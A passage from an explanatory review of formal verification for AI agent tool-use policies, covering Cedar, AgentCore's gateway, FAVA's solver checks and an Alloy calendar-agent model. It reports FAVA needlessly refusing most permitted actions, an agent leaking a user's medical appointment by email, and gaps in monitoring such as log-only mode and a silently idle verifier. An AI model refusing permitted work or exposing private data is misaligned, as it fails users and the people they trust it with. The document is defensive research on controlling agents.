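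The proofs do not cover the Rust code, so every day AWS generates millions of random policies and requests, runs them through both the model and the Rust code, and investigates any disagreement. These comparisons and direct tests of the Rust code found 21 bugs. In one, the Rust code accepted a format for internet addresses that the model rejected, which could affect a rule that limits access to certain addresses.

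Random tests missed other bugs, including one in the Rust code for "in", which checks whether a user belongs to a group. They also missed a case in which the validator never finished, which emerged during the proofs. The agreement between model and code is therefore well tested but not proved. Disselkoen and colleagues report that AWS fixed every bug they list.

The analysis tools could also be wrong. In *SymCert*, Torlak (2026) used Lean to prove that Cedar's translation into formulas is correct and that every counterexample is a request that could occur. This foundation took 505 hours of proof work, but Torlak then built and proved five analyses on it in one working day, including one that checks whether two policies allow the same requests. A demonstration tool based on the analyses found redundant or overlapping rules in three of eight sample applications.

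Torlak's proofs assume that the solver is correct. If the solver wrongly returns a request, a developer can catch the error by running that request through Cedar. The error is much harder to notice if the solver wrongly reports that no such request exists. AWS staff did most of this work on their own product, but the code and proofs are public, and Lean checks the proofs mechanically.

### Cedar in front of an agent's tools

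Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is AWS's platform for running agents. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), its gateway intercepts traffic between agents and tools and evaluates each request against Cedar policies kept outside the agent's code. AWS's *Policy authoring guide* explains that a policy can depend on the caller, the requested action and its input values. Policies can therefore check argument values, which LangChain and LlamaIndex left to developers.

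An example rule in AWS's documentation permits refunds below 1,000. Like ScopeGate's ceiling, it needs a lower bound to exclude negative amounts. A solver can find the missing bound immediately, but only if someone asks it to check.

AWS explains that when a developer adds a policy, AgentCore analyses it together with the existing ones. This matters because a new forbid rule can disable an old permit, as in the photo example. In the strictest mode, AgentCore rejects a policy if the analysis finds any problem.

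The gateway can be set to a "log only" mode, in which it records what Cedar would have decided but does not stop the call. Everything the solver proved about the policy remains true in this mode, but the agent can still make a refund that the policy forbids.

A policy can also bring a model's judgement back into the decision. Classmethod's *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies* describes a rule that compares a score between 0 and 1 with a threshold. The score comes from Guardrails, AWS's service for checking content. Logic can establish what the rule does at each score, but not whether the score is right.

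Oswal and Cadeddu (2026) describe another use of Cedar in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*. Their company, Aurite AI, built a control system that agents must consult before every action. They argue that a supplier cannot list all the actions in advance, because each customer gives its agents different tools. Customers therefore define their own action types. If an agent attempts an action of an undefined type, the system refuses it and records the attempt, so that an operator can decide whether to define that type. The system keeps one record per type, because agents tend to retry and could otherwise fill the log. It stores argument names but not values, since nobody has yet decided which values are sensitive.

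Each new definition requires a new analysis. Cutler and colleagues' to-do application has a rule that lets owners perform any action on their own lists. If an operator later defined an action for making a list public, that rule would permit it immediately, even though no earlier analysis had covered it.

Oswal and Cadeddu have only private pilots and report no measured outcomes. But they report that one of their verifiers checked nothing for fifty days while its status was shown as ready, a failure that no analysis of a policy could have revealed.

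### FAVA: a solver call before each action

Cedar's analyses run when someone writes or changes a policy. In *FAVA*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) propose calling a solver just before each action that has an effect, using a graph of what the agent has done so far. They examined developers' instruction files for coding agents and found that 90% of the projects had rules about order, which a fixed list of permitted tools cannot express. One such rule is not to commit code before running the tests.

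FAVA works in five steps:

1. A language model reads the task and lists its purpose, the data involved, the actions, any conditions and the possible destinations. It links each item to the text that supports it.
2. A fixed procedure turns this list into a graph. The nodes include data sources, tool calls and destinations, and the edges record data flows and required order.
3. Labels such as "secret" spread along the edges, unless a trusted operation such as redaction removes them.
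4. The solver tries to assign capabilities, such as permission to write to one file. It has to grant whatever the next action requires without breaking a policy rule, and it grants as few optional capabilities as possible.
5. The gateway blocks the action if no assignment works. As the agent continues, FAVA adds new events to the graph and repeats the check.

Suppose an agent reads a file containing a password, summarises it and tries to send the summary to a website. Let *H*[*v*, secret] mean that secret data has reached node *v*, and *A*[*v*, send] that node *v* may send data to the network. The solver receives three conditions:

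- The label spreads from the file to the summary to the sending step, so *H*[sending step, secret] is true.
- The action needs network access, so *A*[sending step, send] must be true.
- The policy requires ¬(*H*[*v*, secret] ∧ *A*[*v*, send]) for every node *v*.

No assignment can satisfy all three. Summarising does not remove the label, because a summary might repeat the password. The solver then runs again to extract the path from the file to the website, which FAVA reports as the counterexample. In the photo example, a solution was a request that exposed a mistake, whereas in FAVA a solution is a safe way to grant permissions, and if none exists, the action would break the policy.

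Zhang and colleagues state that this check is sound, meaning that any assignment the solver accepts obeys every rule in the policy for the finite graph it received. If the language model did not recognise the password as secret, the graph would lack that label, and the solver would correctly find no violation in the graph. The guarantee also depends on every action passing through the gateway.

#### What the evaluation measured

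Zhang and colleagues tested FAVA on 801 cases and report that it made the right decision in 90.5% of them. It blocked 631 of 638 forbidden actions but allowed only 94 of 163 permitted ones. The last column shows the score of a guard that blocks everything, calculated from the same counts:

| Test set | Forbidden actions blocked | Permitted actions allowed | Correct decisions | Blocking everything |
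|---|---|---|---|---|
| OctoBench | 196 of 201 | 1 of 16 | 90.8% | 92.6% |
| OpenAgentSafety | 301 of 303 | 2 of 56 | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| ActPlane, public cases | 20 of 20 | 15 of 15 | 100% | 57.1% |
| ActPlane, recorded traces | 114 of 114 | 76 of 76 | 100% | 60.0% |

On the two largest sets, FAVA did no better than refusing every action, allowing only three of their 72 permitted actions. Its advantage comes entirely from the ActPlane cases. Zhang and colleagues treat the recorded traces as a diagnostic because the benchmark supplied the evidence of each violation. Their versions of two rival systems also made no errors on this set. A guard based only on prompts also had a perfect score on the 35 public cases.

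The solver itself was fast, taking a median of 0.845 milliseconds per check. But 521 of the 607 timed checks involved graphs of only one or two nodes, which are too small to show how well FAVA follows data through a long task.

Many of the needless refusals happen because FAVA blocks any action whose task the language model has classed as sensitive, dangerous or ambiguous, even when the solver finds no violation. In one case, a user wanted to send an apology that quoted an offensive remark, and FAVA treated the quotation as new abuse. In another, FAVA allowed an action because the model had missed a project's rules about tests, so the solver had no condition to enforce. Zhang and colleagues conclude that improvements should focus on the language model's extraction step, not on the solver's rules.

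### Alloy and the calendar agent

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) covers an earlier step, how people decide which properties to check. In its example, an agent resolves calendar clashes. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a meeting with a colleague. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the appointment in its email to colleagues. There is no attacker, and the agent is allowed to use both the calendar and email.

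To anticipate such failures, they adapt a method from aviation and other safety-critical fields. Developers list everyone the agent could affect, what each person values and how the agent's behaviour could make them lose it. Bob values prompt notice of changes and the user values privacy, so the agent has to email Bob about a change but leave out the reason.

Doshi and colleagues then modelled the agent in Alloy, a language for describing systems in logic. Its analyser examines every sequence of steps up to a fixed length, so, like the check of Antahkarana, it covers only a small model. The analyser quickly found a sequence in which private data reached an outside email when there were no policies, and found none when the policies were in place. It also confirmed that the agent could still create an event, move it and notify the participants, so the policies don't achieve safety just by blocking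 everything.

This result applies to a model of the agent. The software that would enforce the policies was still future work, and it would need reliable labels for private data. Doshi and colleagues want tools to supply these labels through an extension of the Model Context Protocol (MCP).

### Where the translation from ordinary language fails

| Method | Does the policy have the property? | Does the software enforce the policy? | Is the property what people wanted? |
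|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar's solver analyses | Yes, for every valid request | Not covered | Not covered, though counterexamples help people judge |
| Lean model and tests of Cedar's code | Only general properties, such as forbid over permit | Strong evidence for the decision engine | Not covered |
| AgentCore's gateway | Relies on Cedar's analyses | Yes, for calls that pass through it in enforcing mode | Flags some suspicious policies |
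| FAVA | Yes, for the current graph | Yes, if every action passes through its gateway | Depends on a language model's reading |
| Alloy study | Yes, up to a fixed number of steps | Not yet built | Hazard analysis helps people choose |

No solver can answer the question in the last column, because the formula does not contain what people wanted. Even careful specialists can change a requirement's meaning when they translate it. One of Doshi and colleagues' requirements is that the agent promptly notify "all other event attendees" of a change, but their formal version requires an email to "every event attendee", which would include the user who asked for the change. An extra email is harmless, but a solver would have enforced a serious mistake just as strictly.

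AgentCore lets developers describe a rule in plain English and uses a model to translate it into Cedar. The service checks the result against the tool descriptions and flags policies that are too permissive, too restrictive or impossible to satisfy. These checks can catch a rule that allows everything or nothing, but they may miss a wrong rule that does neither. Suppose a manager writes, "The agent may refund up to £1,000, but anything above £200 needs a supervisor", and the translation drops the second half. The remaining rule is valid Cedar and looks like a sensible limit. In the earlier test of one-step translation, ownership conditions were often dropped in the same way.

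A solver could catch the missing half if somebody separately stated the property that every refund above £200 needs approval. But if the same model wrote both the policy and this property from the manager's sentence, it could make the same mistake twice, and the solver would report that they agree. The manager therefore has to confirm the property. The solver can make this easier by producing a concrete request to judge instead of a formula, such as a £900 refund that no supervisor has seen. The manager will know at once that the agent should not be able to issue that refund.
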